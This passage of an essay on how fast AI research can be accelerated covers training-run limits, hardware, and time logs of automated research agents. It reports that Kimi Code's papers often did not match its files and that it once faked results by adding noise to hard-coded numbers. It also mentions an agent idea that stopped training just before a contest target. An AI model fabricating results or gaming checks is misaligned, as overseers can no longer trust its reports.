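| One passage per chip, no losses | 16,384 | 4.1 days |
| One-day run, no losses | 68,000 | 1 day |
| One-day run, limited by links | 217,000 to 388,000 | 1 day |
| Latency floor | unlimited | 5 minutes |

The last row comes from the latency formula. Trinity Large has 60 layers, so each step would take at least 2.2 milliseconds, and 139,000 steps would take at least five minutes. Nobody could train it that fast, because the formula leaves out several sequential operations, including those of the optimizer, and assumes that the links can carry any amount of data. But even if the true floor were 100 times higher, it would be a little over eight hours.

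Larger batches would help less than one might expect from these figures. If Arcee's batches were at the critical size as McCandlish and his co-authors defined it, the run would still need about 70,000 steps even with unlimited batches. Arcee's batches may well have already exceeded the critical size. Extending Zhang and colleagues' law to 17 trillion tokens gives a critical size of about 38 million tokens, although Trinity used Muon, which should raise that size. The law is also unreliable at this scale, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied it to at most 152 billion tokens. Most of the possible time savings would have to come from faster steps.

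Trammell's claim that more compute allows more experiments in parallel but can't shorten any one of them is therefore too strong for present-day pretraining. A company can usually get one result sooner by putting more chips on the run. This reduces its overall throughput, because those chips aren't available for other experiments and each does less useful work. A company with a fixed number of chips has to decide which results are urgent enough to justify that loss.

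### Reinforcement learning has a higher floor

In pretraining, the model has the whole passage and can learn to predict all its tokens at the same time. In reinforcement learning, it has to write its own answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. One training step can therefore require tens of thousands of sequential passes through the model.

By the same latency estimate, one pass through 60 layers, with two multiplications per layer at nine microseconds each, takes at least 1.1 milliseconds, which allows at most about 930 tokens per second. A reinforcement learning step that generates a 50,000-token answer would therefore take at least 54 seconds, about 25,000 times the 2.2-millisecond minimum for a pretraining step.

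Actual speeds are often lower. At 100 tokens per second, a 50,000-token answer takes a little over eight minutes. If the company waits for such answers before each of 1,000 updates, generating them takes almost six days. More chips let the model generate more answers at once, but they don't finish the longest one much sooner. A small, fast model can partly remedy this by predicting several tokens ahead for the large model to check together, which works better when the text is predictable.

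Long tasks make the delay much worse. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including the time an agent spends running programs or waiting for other systems. If an episode takes two hours and the company waits for one to finish before each update, 1,000 updates take 83 days. With the day-long tasks of Peng and colleagues, 100 updates would take 100 days.

Larger batches can shorten a training run somewhat. McCandlish and his co-authors expected gradients to be noisier in complex reinforcement learning tasks, because chance affects what happens and it is hard to tell which actions led to success. Noisier gradients raise the critical batch size, so a company can learn from thousands of attempts at once and may need fewer updates, though it still has to wait for the attempts to finish.

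Many developers instead use asynchronous training, in which some chips keep updating the model's parameters while others are still generating attempts, so neither group has to wait for the other. The drawback is that the attempts come from older versions of the model. They show which actions worked for those versions, but the current one may behave differently.

If each attempt lasts H hours and the developer accepts only attempts that started at most k updates ago, updates can come at most once every H/k hours. With two-hour attempts and a limit of four updates, that is one update every 30 minutes, so 1,000 updates take 21 days instead of 83. A looser limit allows more frequent updates but makes the data less useful. The developer can correct for differences between model versions by weighting the attempts, but this adds noise, and very old attempts can make training unstable.

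A developer can avoid the wait in other ways. It can discard the slowest attempts, but then the model learns mainly from tasks it can finish quickly. The developer can score the model's work partway through a long task, if it can reliably tell whether the work is going well. Or it can train the model on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over. Each method replaces the full result with something available sooner, so whether it saves time depends on how well it teaches the model to do the long task.

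### Faster chips and links

Faster chips shorten each step without requiring larger batches or older data. Atkins told VentureBeat that pretraining Trinity Large would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of Nvidia chips, compared with 33 days on B300s. That is roughly the twofold to threefold speedup a company can get by waiting for a new generation of chips.

For the largest runs, faster chips are of limited use without better links between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to H100 clusters and estimated how large a three-month run could become before efficiency fell substantially. Cutting all latencies to a tenth raised the limit from 2 × 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP. Extending the fast links inside each machine to the whole cluster raised it to 4 × 10^29 alone. Making both changes raised it to 5 × 10^31, about 2,500 times the original limit.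 They thought a tenfold reduction in latency was perhaps the most that current kinds of technology could achieve.

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many separate chips, but a wafer-scale processor uses nearly the whole wafer as one device, so data can move between its parts much faster than across a network. This helps most when a model generates text one token at a time, as in reinforcement learning, and less in pretraining the largest models, which still requires many connected devices. No chip can shorten the time an agent spends waiting for an outside program or a real-world event.

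### Better code and algorithms

Developers can also shorten a run without changing the chips. The best public record of how far this can go is the NanoGPT speedrun, the small-model training contest with the 31-fold gain described earlier. Every run uses one machine with eight H100s, so all of the improvement came from software. Some changes made each step faster, and others reduced the number of steps.

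In July 2026, METR estimated the cost of this progress by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model estimate the work behind each record. The 82 records up to April 2026 took very roughly 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Early on, each 1% improvement cost only around $200, because contributors mostly brought in known techniques. From the start of 2025, each 1% took about 16 hours, or $2,500, and that cost stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell by more than half. METR warned that its figures probably miss some of the work, such as the research behind ideas that contributors borrowed.

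METR then gave six AI models the code from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds to run, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to speed it up. Retesting confirmed no gains from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The largest gains were about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 got much of its gain by cutting the planned number of steps from 1,450 to 1,390.

METR used these results to calculate each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but both figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, the horizons would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5.

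The agents might have done better under other conditions. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought its setup was inefficient, though it doubted that a cheaper one would raise the largest gains much. The study also didn't test people working with AI, which may be more effective than either alone. Both of the best-performing models now have successors.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got a much more dramatic result from a test it gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

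The two tests differ mainly in their starting points. Contributors had already spent almost two years improving the speedrun code and had found most of the easy gains. Anthropic says its figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't treat it as a real-world training speedup. The growth from three to 52 times is good evidence that the models became far better at optimising code, but poor evidence that they could make a frontier run 52 times faster.

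Frontier code probably can't be sped up that much. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about how far chips fall short of their peak speed, even code that kept them at their peak would do the same calculations only about three to seven times faster in pretraining and five to 20 times faster in reinforcement learning. Larger gains would require changing the calculations, for example with an algorithm that needs fewer steps. During the Trinity run, Arcee gained about 5% by upgrading its training software, which may be more typical once a system works well.

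Changes that suit a small model may also fail on a large one. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described most as fiddling with settings, which is less useful for other models. One rejected idea stopped training part of the model just before the run reached the contest's target. A frontier training run has no such fixed target, and its cluster has network delays that don't arise on a single machine.

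Changes are also much harder to check at full scale. METR could rerun an agent's solution more than 40 times and detect improvements of around 1%, because each run took under two minutes. A company can't repeat a two-month pretraining run 40 times to find out whether a change helped.

Some gains do carry over to larger models. Muon was first developed for the speedrun, and Arcee and DeepSeek later used it to train models thousands of times larger than the contest's. METR estimates that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which was released in 2019, has fallen about 700-fold in total, though companies can use such gains to train better models instead of shortening runs.

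## How much of an automated researcher's time goes to waiting?

In time logs published in 2026, AI agents doing AI research usually spent well over half of their time waiting for experiments, with a range of 35% to 95%. Faster thinking alone would therefore speed up most of these agents very little. The agents already do their own part of the work so quickly that waiting takes up most of their time, so the logs are a poor guide to how much faster agents are than people.

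### What the logs measured

The most detailed logs come from Peng and colleagues, whose agents had up to a day to improve a small model with 9 billion parameters. Six agents each attempted five tasks, always starting from the same model. One task was to make the model better at operating a computer terminal, one at fixing software, one at solving competition mathematics problems, and two at using tools during a conversation.

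Peng and colleagues divided each run into episodes and sorted them by activity. Waiting for training, together with submitting models and having them graded, took 35% to 95% of elapsed time in the 28 runs with a usable breakdown. The 35% comes from GPT-6-Astra's run on the terminal task, where another 36% of the time has no recorded activity. If the agent spent all that time waiting, the share for that run was 71%. The shares were 63% to 88% for fixing software, 69% to 92% for one of the tool-use tasks and 76% to 91% for mathematics. These figures leave out some training time, because an episode that combined training with another activity was counted as the other activity.

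*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed coding agents writing whole research papers. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. The agents had a single Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, and five of the topics didn't need a GPU. A paper took Claude Code 13.0 hours on average, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Experiments took 67% to 83% of the time, and the rest went to finding an idea, writing and revising.

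Those shares include planning and coding the experiments, so the share of time the agents spent waiting was smaller. Some agents also skipped experiments, which left them less to wait for. In 77% of Kimi Code's papers, the results or methods didn't match the agent's own files, and in one case it had produced its results by adding random variation to numbers it had written into the code.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated waiting from the agents' own work more cleanly. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, spent 104 hours post-training a model with 4 billion parameters. They spent 87% of their combined time waiting for jobs and about 9% working, including 3.6% reasoning. A typical turn of work lasted four seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours. The finished model scored 67.3 on the tests the agents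 used to guide their work, compared with 66.5 for the original developer's post-trained version. On tests the agents never saw, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), one research agent spent 90% of its time running experiments. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) required their agent to run one experiment at a time and do no work while the job queued and ran. A typical run took about 2.5 hours.

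Agents that do other work can spend their time quite differently. On the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the language model's computation took 71% to 98% of the running time, so a faster model would have shortened the runs considerably. In the coding sessions in *TraceLab* (2026), 92.3% of the time passed between the agent's last action and the user's next message, a delay that full automation would remove.

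### How much would faster thinking help?

By Amdahl's law, an agent that spends a share w of its time waiting can become at most 1/w times faster, even if its own work takes no time. The limit is 2.9 times at 35% waiting, 1.5 times at 67% and 1.05 times at 95%. The true limit for the 67% agent is somewhat higher because part of its experiment time was planning and coding. The limit for the 35% run could be as low as 1.4 times, depending on what happened in the unrecorded time.

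These limits apply to further improvements in agents that are already fast. They don't limit the gain over a person, who takes longer over the thinking and coding. Suppose a person ran the same experiments on the same machines but took k times as long as the agent over everything else. The person's project would last w + k(1 − w) for each unit of the agent's time. Replacing the person with an infinitely fast thinker would then make the research

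1 + k(1 − w)/w

times faster. The table gives the result for two values of k.

| Agent's waiting share | Source of the share | Limit on speeding up the agent further | Limit compared with a person who takes 10 times as long | Limit compared with a person who takes 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Lowest run in Peng and colleagues | 2.9 | 20 | 57 |
| 67% | Lowest share in Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 | 5.9 | 16 |
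| 87% | All agents in Zhou and colleagues | 1.15 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 95% | Highest run in Peng and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

So an agent that waits 87% of the time may already be several times faster than a person, even though faster thinking would add at most 15% to its speed. None of the three studies timed people on the same tasks, so the values of 10 and 30 are only illustrative. People might also run fewer experiments and choose them more carefully, which would shrink the agent's advantage.

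The formula also does not account for faster AI shortening the wait when the experiment consists largely of a language model writing text. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a research agent improved a system in which a second language model wrote strategies for simulated players. The research agent's work took 41% of the 62.2 hours and testing took the other 59%, so speeding up only the research agent could have made the project at most 1.7 times faster. But the second model's writing took up 86% to 97% of the testing time, and the simulations took very little. If both models had been infinitely fast, only about 2% to 8% of the original time would have remained, a speed-up of at least 12 times.

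### Larger experiments

The experiments in these logs were small, and most took minutes or hours, whereas pretraining a frontier model probably takes about two months. An agent that does 15 minutes of work for each two-hour experiment waits 89% of the time. If the experiment took three weeks and the agent still did 15 minutes of work, it would wait 99.95% of the time.

An agent would probably prepare more carefully for a three-week run than for a two-hour one. It might read more papers, check its code again or try the idea on a smaller model first. This extra work would lower the share of its time spent waiting, but it would speed up the research only if it saved a run. A comparison of waiting shares between small and large projects therefore has to account for how much work the agents chose to do, as well as how long the experiments took.

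### Working during the wait

Peng and colleagues may have caused more waiting than necessary in their benchmark by instructing agents to keep processes in the foreground, which discouraged them from doing other work while a model trained. Zhou and colleagues' system instead let an agent run several jobs in the background and receive each result as soon as it was ready.

The agents in that system still waited 87% of the time, mainly because they had already filled their chips with work. Jobs occupied 93% of the available chip-hours, and chips sat idle waiting for an agent to assign work for less than 1%. The agents did most of their thinking while the chips were busy, so even instantaneous thinking would have freed less than 1% more chip time. The 15% gain calculated from Amdahl's law is too high here because the formula applies only when thinking and experiments take turns.

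If an agent plans or analyses while an experiment runs, its own work at best adds no time to the experiment's. This is equivalent to doing that work instantly, so the same limit applies. Running other experiments in parallel can get past the limit if there are spare chips, but it increases throughput without producing any single result sooner. The four agents had almost no spare chips. It is unclear from their log whether they were short of time or chips, since more chips would have let them run more jobs at once and perhaps finish some of them sooner.

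Better engineering could also have shortened the waits a little. The chips were computing for only about 75% of the available time. During reinforcement learning, many were nearly idle while the model finished its longest answers, which wasted 155 of the 3,315 available chip-hours. Starting up jobs and evaluations used about 90 more.

Agents sometimes stop before their time is up, because they have run out of ideas or think they have finished. Peng and colleagues allowed 96 hours for the five tasks, but the agents used between 56.9 and 87.0 hours. The agent with the best average score, Kimi-K3, used 73.0 hours, and the one that used the most, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, came fourth. On a forecasting task in *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of research challenges for agents with one graphics card, Codex stopped after an average of 38% of the time allowed.

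### Choosing better experiments

An agent can also make faster progress by learning more from each experiment. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a system that groups untested ideas, ranks them by how promising they look and decides which to try next. It also checks that the code carries out the idea, so that the agent doesn't draw the wrong conclusion from the result. On a task to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, AIM matched its strongest rival's best score up to 3.1 times faster by the clock, although both used the same language model. Without the part that groups and ranks ideas, AIM's final score fell from 90.5 to 85.9.

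If thinking took no time, the agents of Zhou and colleagues would be about 1.15 times faster. If they also needed only a third as many experiments to make the same progress, they would be about 3.4 times faster. The 3.4 figure is probably optimistic for model training. The attention task allowed up to 300 experiments in six hours, so a system could learn quickly which ideas worked. On a task about choosing training data, AIM scored 61.8 and a rival that kept refining its best solution scored 82.7.

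Simple checks can also prevent long waits. In Peng and colleagues' terminal task, GPT-5.6-Sol tried three times to continue training an existing model, but a wrong file path made each run start from random weights. The model from the third run solved none of the 50 validation tasks. After the agent corrected the path, a model trained with the same data and settings solved 12. Checking that the right model had loaded would have taken far less time than the three training runs.

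Within the first hour, all four of Zhou and colleagues' agents chose the same main source of training data, and they never compared it with another source under otherwise equal conditions. Their best score reached 60 within a day but rose only about seven points over the next three days. Zhou and colleagues link the slowdown to this narrow range of ideas.

The project could have afforded to let those agents think for longer. Their own use of Claude cost $1,074 of the roughly $11,800 total, so doubling it would have raised the total by about 9%, and they could have done much of the extra thinking during the waits. But the agents were four copies of one model and may have reached the same conclusions again. They would have needed different ideas, which a longer search from the same starting point doesn't reliably produce.

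### Faster chips did not raise the scores

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better hardware would improve an agent's research. They had Codex, running GPT-5.4, repeat the eight topics that needed a graphics chip, with three papers on each. It had eight Nvidia H100s, which are much faster than the A6000, and a budget matched to that of the earlier runs. (One passage in the paper gives the number of chips as one.) The average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10. Scores rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four.

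The fall is too small to suggest that better chips made the research worse. The result is better evidence that extra hardware brought no large improvement. Each average covers only 24 papers, and the AI agents that reviewed them had very different standards. Across all 117 papers, the strictest reviewer gave an average score of 2.9 and the most lenient gave 5.7.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak experimental design held Codex back, and their inspection of its papers supports this. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, the fewest of the three agents, and often presented its work as a pilot study. In 41% of its papers, the evidence was too thin, such as a single small dataset or one model size. An agent that plans so few experiments gains little from being able to run many more.

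Hardware is likely to matter more for agents that plan better. Zhou and colleagues' agents kept their chips busy 93% of the time, so more or faster chips would have let them test more ideas or get results sooner. But even these agents might not have gained much from the added computing power in the last two days, when they were mostly merging and refining versions of models they already had.

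## Can small runs stand in for large ones?

Small runs can replace large ones for many questions about a model's design and training settings, as long as researchers test several model sizes and tune each one carefully. They are less reliable for choosing training data, for judging skills that small models lack, and for methods whose advantage grows with scale. Researchers use small or short runs, called proxy runs, to predict the results of larger ones, mainly to decide which ideas to test at a larger scale.

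### How much time a short test saves

Five-minute tests like Karpathy's allow more rounds in an hour (12) than three-day tests allow in a month (10), not counting the agent's own working time.

| Length of each test | Consecutive rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,640 |
| 30 minutes | 1,440 |
| 2 hours | 360 |
| 3 days | 10 |
| 3 weeks | 1 |

A team can combine short and long tests. In a 30-day month, it could run five-minute tests for three weeks, which is 6,048 rounds, and then use the other nine days for three three-day tests of the best results. Whether that beats spending the month on ten three-day tests depends on how well success at five minutes predicts success at three days.

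### Scaling-law ladders

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The usual form is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

To estimate the constants, researchers train a "ladder" of small models of increasing size, with more data for the larger ones. At each size they try many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate) and keep the best result. They fit the formula to those results and check it on a somewhat larger model left out of the fit. To compare two designs, they build a ladder for each and see which reaches a given loss with less compute.

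Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) tested how small models can be and still predict the results of larger ones. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a law. With 64 they got a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one. They think poor tuning explains why other researchers found series of small models unreliable.

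This much tuning is feasible because the computing required for a run rises with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much computing as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Doing 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters therefore uses about a third as much computing as a single billion-parameter run. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip. The largest of the four require 64 times as much computing, so they should take less than three days. The runs don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with 1,024 chips could finish all 1,024 runs in that time.

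Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on whether a language model's normalisation layers should go before or after each block's main calculation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the model in a stable range. The ladder favoured putting them before, which agrees with the accepted answer, and used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and one way of extending the curves suggested that putting the layers after would become the better choice at sizes they hadn't tested.

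That reversal came from uncertainty about E. As models grow, the other two terms shrink and the predicted loss approaches E, but small models' losses are so far above E that they provide little information about its value. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of runs and got widely varying estimates. They found that their laws worked well up to about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, and they warn against relying on extrapolation much further out.

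A model with 10 trillion parameters is about 300,000 times as large as the largest model in their ladder, so a company that wants a dependable forecast also needs much larger test runs. A run with a trillion parameters would need about a hundredth of the computing of the full run. If the full run takes two months, each trillion-parameter run would still take about six days on a tenth of the chips.

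Ladders also depend on the assumption that a lower loss means a more capable model. This seems to hold when every model trains on the same data, but it fails when the data changes, because some text is easier to predict. Predicting scores on particular tasks directly is also hard. Earlier work by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method for research on models but not yet for research on data.

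### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers can also use small models to find good hyperparameters for a large one. One approach scales the initial parameters and the size of the updates with the model's width, so that the best learning rate stays about the same at every size. Another finds the best values at several small sizes and extends the trend to the large model. This suits batch size, since the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

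Either approach avoids searching for settings at full size. If a model takes two months to pretrain, comparing 16 combinations of settings would take 32 months if the runs happened one after another, or require 16 times as many chips if they happened at once.

Both approaches rely on the best settings changing smoothly with size, or hardly changing at all. Lourie and colleagues found that imperfect settings hurt larger models less. The share of randomly chosen combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They also tried to model in detail how the effect of each setting changes with size and had no consistent success, but ignoring the change altogether worked fairly well. Roughly right settings may therefore be good enough for a large model, though even the largest model they tested was tiny by frontier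 standards.

### Branching from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Developers can branch a run by starting several continuations from the same checkpoint and changing one thing in each, such as the mix of data. Testing a change to the last tenth of a 33-day run like Trinity Large's would then take 3.3 days. Most post-training research already works this way, because many experiments start from one pretrained model.

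Branching assumes that a change works when introduced late in training and that any further training won't undo its effect. It is of little use for testing a new architecture, because the saved parameters usually don't fit it, and it can't test changes to early training.

Anthropic has tried branching with an automated researcher and a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training (training to behave as its developers intend). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety-test scores and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

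Sonnet 5 could not have tested 50 solutions in 60 hours if each had required a new pretraining run. Working directly on the large model also removed the need to transfer the solution from a smaller one. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it.

### Stopping weak runs early

Researchers can save time on unpromising runs by predicting how they will end. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe one way to do this for five-minute tests. Every 30 seconds, a program fits a curve to the loss so far,

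loss = a × t^(−b) + c

where t is the time since the run started and a, b and c are constants. It extends the curve to the five-minute mark and stops the run if the predicted loss is clearly worse than the best result so far, plus a margin for error.

The paper reports that this stopped 54.3% of runs after an average of 37.6% of their allotted time, which implies that the average run lasted about two thirds of the full length. At the same rates, a three-week test would last about two weeks on average. All of the time saved comes from failed runs, though, because a run that will set a record has to continue to the end.

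The method relies on early progress to predict the final result, so it may discard a change that slows learning at first but helps later. Forecasts are especially risky before the learning rate starts to fall, because the loss often drops faster once it does. A wider margin keeps more of the changes that help late but saves less time.

### What five-minute tests have found

Karpathy's autoresearch is the best-known example of research with very short tests. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and the larger model's training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* (anwarshamim01).

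So the gains carried over, but only to a model with twice as many layers. Karpathy expects the leading companies to have many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger scales, though he concedes this is much more complex than his own experiment. Similarly, nanochat, his project for training small chat models, accepts a speed-up only if the idea works at different model depths.

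AutoResearch-RL adds reinforcement learning to Karpathy's loop, so the agent learns from its experiments how to propose better ones. Its reported gains shrank quickly as experiments accumulated.

| Running time | Experiments | Best loss | Fall in loss per 100 further experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2.847 | |
| One night | 101 | 2.681 | 0.166 |
| Two nights | 205 | 2.661 | 0.019 |
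| Weekend | 618 | 2.634 | 0.007 |
| One week | 2,147 | 2.608 | 0.002 |

By the end of the week, an experiment was yielding about a hundredth as much as on the first night.

The paper has too many faults to support much on its own. It lists "Claude AI" of "Deepmind" as an author, although Claude belongs to Anthropic. Its agent is supposedly a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic doesn't publish that model's parameters. The abstract reports about 300 overnight experiments, while the results section reports 101. The paper also reports that early stopping allows 1.35 times as many experiments per hour, but its formula gives 1.52. Its system completed only 9% more experiments overnight than a random search did.

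The losses of 2.6 to 2.8 are also hard to explain. On what is supposed to be the same benchmark, Karpathy's original system went from 0.998 to 0.970 in 126 experiments, according to anwarshamim01.

Safdar and Saadeldin provide better evidence that gains shrink. Their agent designed an image-recognition model, and the first change it kept, a standard component missing from the starting design, accounted for 79.5% of the total improvement on the first dataset. The successful ideas among its first six raised accuracy by an average of 5.71 percentage points. Only six of the last 29 ideas in the same phase succeeded, and those raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 points.

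The kind of idea tested matters as well as the number. Prime Intellect, an AI company, recorded about 10,000 runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a model with 124 million parameters. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Small runs let an agent search a familiar area thoroughly, but after that, more of the same runs add little.

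### When results don't carry over

The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's project started with a model of 5.8 million parameters and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in 10 categories. When it moved to a model of 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, three of its earlier choices turned out to be wrong. The project lasted about ten weeks, and the agent's jobs were queued or training for roughly 90% of that time. The agent submitted about 150 jobs, and the longest took six days.

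| Choice | Effect on accuracy with the smaller model | Effect on accuracy with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on blends of two images | 0.68 points worse | 0.77 points better |
| Making the target answers slightly less certain | 0.13 points worse | 0.30 points better |
| No longer skipping layers at random during training | 0.46 points better | 0.60 points worse |

The agent had carried over the old training settings without questioning them and then spent several experiments correcting them. It rechecked them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions in which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change. A typical run takes 2.5 hours, so a retest takes little time compared with the experiments it could save.

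These reversals are weaker evidence about scale than they look, because the dataset changed along with the model and the training procedure varied between phases. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two reversals to the larger number of categories, and only the third to the model's greater capacity. The case does show that a setting can go from helpful to harmful between two very small experiments.

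Anthropic had a more striking success with small models, but less success with a large one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, from 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher to 100% if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

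Small models made that pace possible. Wen and colleagues chose a strong model with 4 billion parameters and a weak one with 0.5 billion, partly because each training run would take less than two hours. The nine agents shared 800 hours, or about 89 hours each, which was enough for more than 40 consecutive runs. If each run had taken three weeks, no agent could have finished one in five days.

The agents' ideas transferred only partly to other domains. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, discovered on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second method the researchers tried recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

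Wen and colleagues then tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, well below the record. The method relied on the untrained model's preferences between two answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly. The test covered only one idea and one way of measuring, so it is poor evidence that small-model research can't transfer, but it does show that a high score on a small model doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one.

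A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, and allowed about 30 minutes of training on a single chip per attempt. For every problem, the chosen method still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used.

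The follow-up instead required agents to do well on three to five tests at once for each problem, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the results did not generalise. Some failures of transfer may therefore come from proxy tests that are too narrow, in which case adding tests would help more than adding parameters. That would be good for the speed of research, because different tests of one model can run in parallel. Still, a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the gap between these models and a frontier one.

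Other automated research has not tested whether its results transfer to larger models. Zhou and colleagues chose a 4-billion-parameter model because agents could train and evaluate it many times in one project, and they did not try the result on a larger one. *AutoSFT* (2026), which had an agent choose and write fine-tuning data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, did not test a larger model either, but notes that one might learn skills from extra data that the smaller model could not.

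### Methods whose advantage grows with scale

Small tests can also undervalue a good idea. By one estimate, better algorithms made language model pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

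Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested helped about as much at every size they tried. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was the main exception. It needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target loss, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to the large training budgets of 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350 times.

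The other exception was a correction to a scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from a series of small models that developers with more compute should enlarge their models much faster than their datasets. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the mistake to details that matter most in small models, including how to count parameters and how long to raise the learning rate at the start of a run. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the gap between them widens in larger models. By 2023, the correction improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7, though it is unclear how many developers had followed the old recipe.

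Together, the transformer and the correction account for 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that researchers may struggle to recognise the most important ideas without large experiments, and that some ideas might look harmful in small models and help only in large ones.

Their own experiments partly answer this worry. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, and these small models already showed that the transformer's lead was growing with scale. A researcher who tested at a single small size would have underestimated the transformer, but runs at several sizes could have revealed the trend. The Kaplan correction is more troubling, because in that case runs at several sizes gave the wrong answer, which took about two years to correct.

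The 88% figure is a long extrapolation from tiny models, of the kind that Lourie and colleagues warn about. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two designs' slopes by 25%. Better tuning of the LSTMs could change the result more, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and ran no experiments on data.

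### How many questions need a large run?

Whether small runs can stand in for large ones depends largely on the kind of research. On the optimistic view, researchers can answer most questions with little compute by choosing the right scale and tuning properly, and then confirm the few ideas that work with larger runs. The pessimistic view is that researchers can answer only minor questions with small runs, because the problems that determine how good a frontier model will be appear only at or near full size.

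| Kind of research | What small runs can show | Why a larger run may still be necessary |
|---|---|---|
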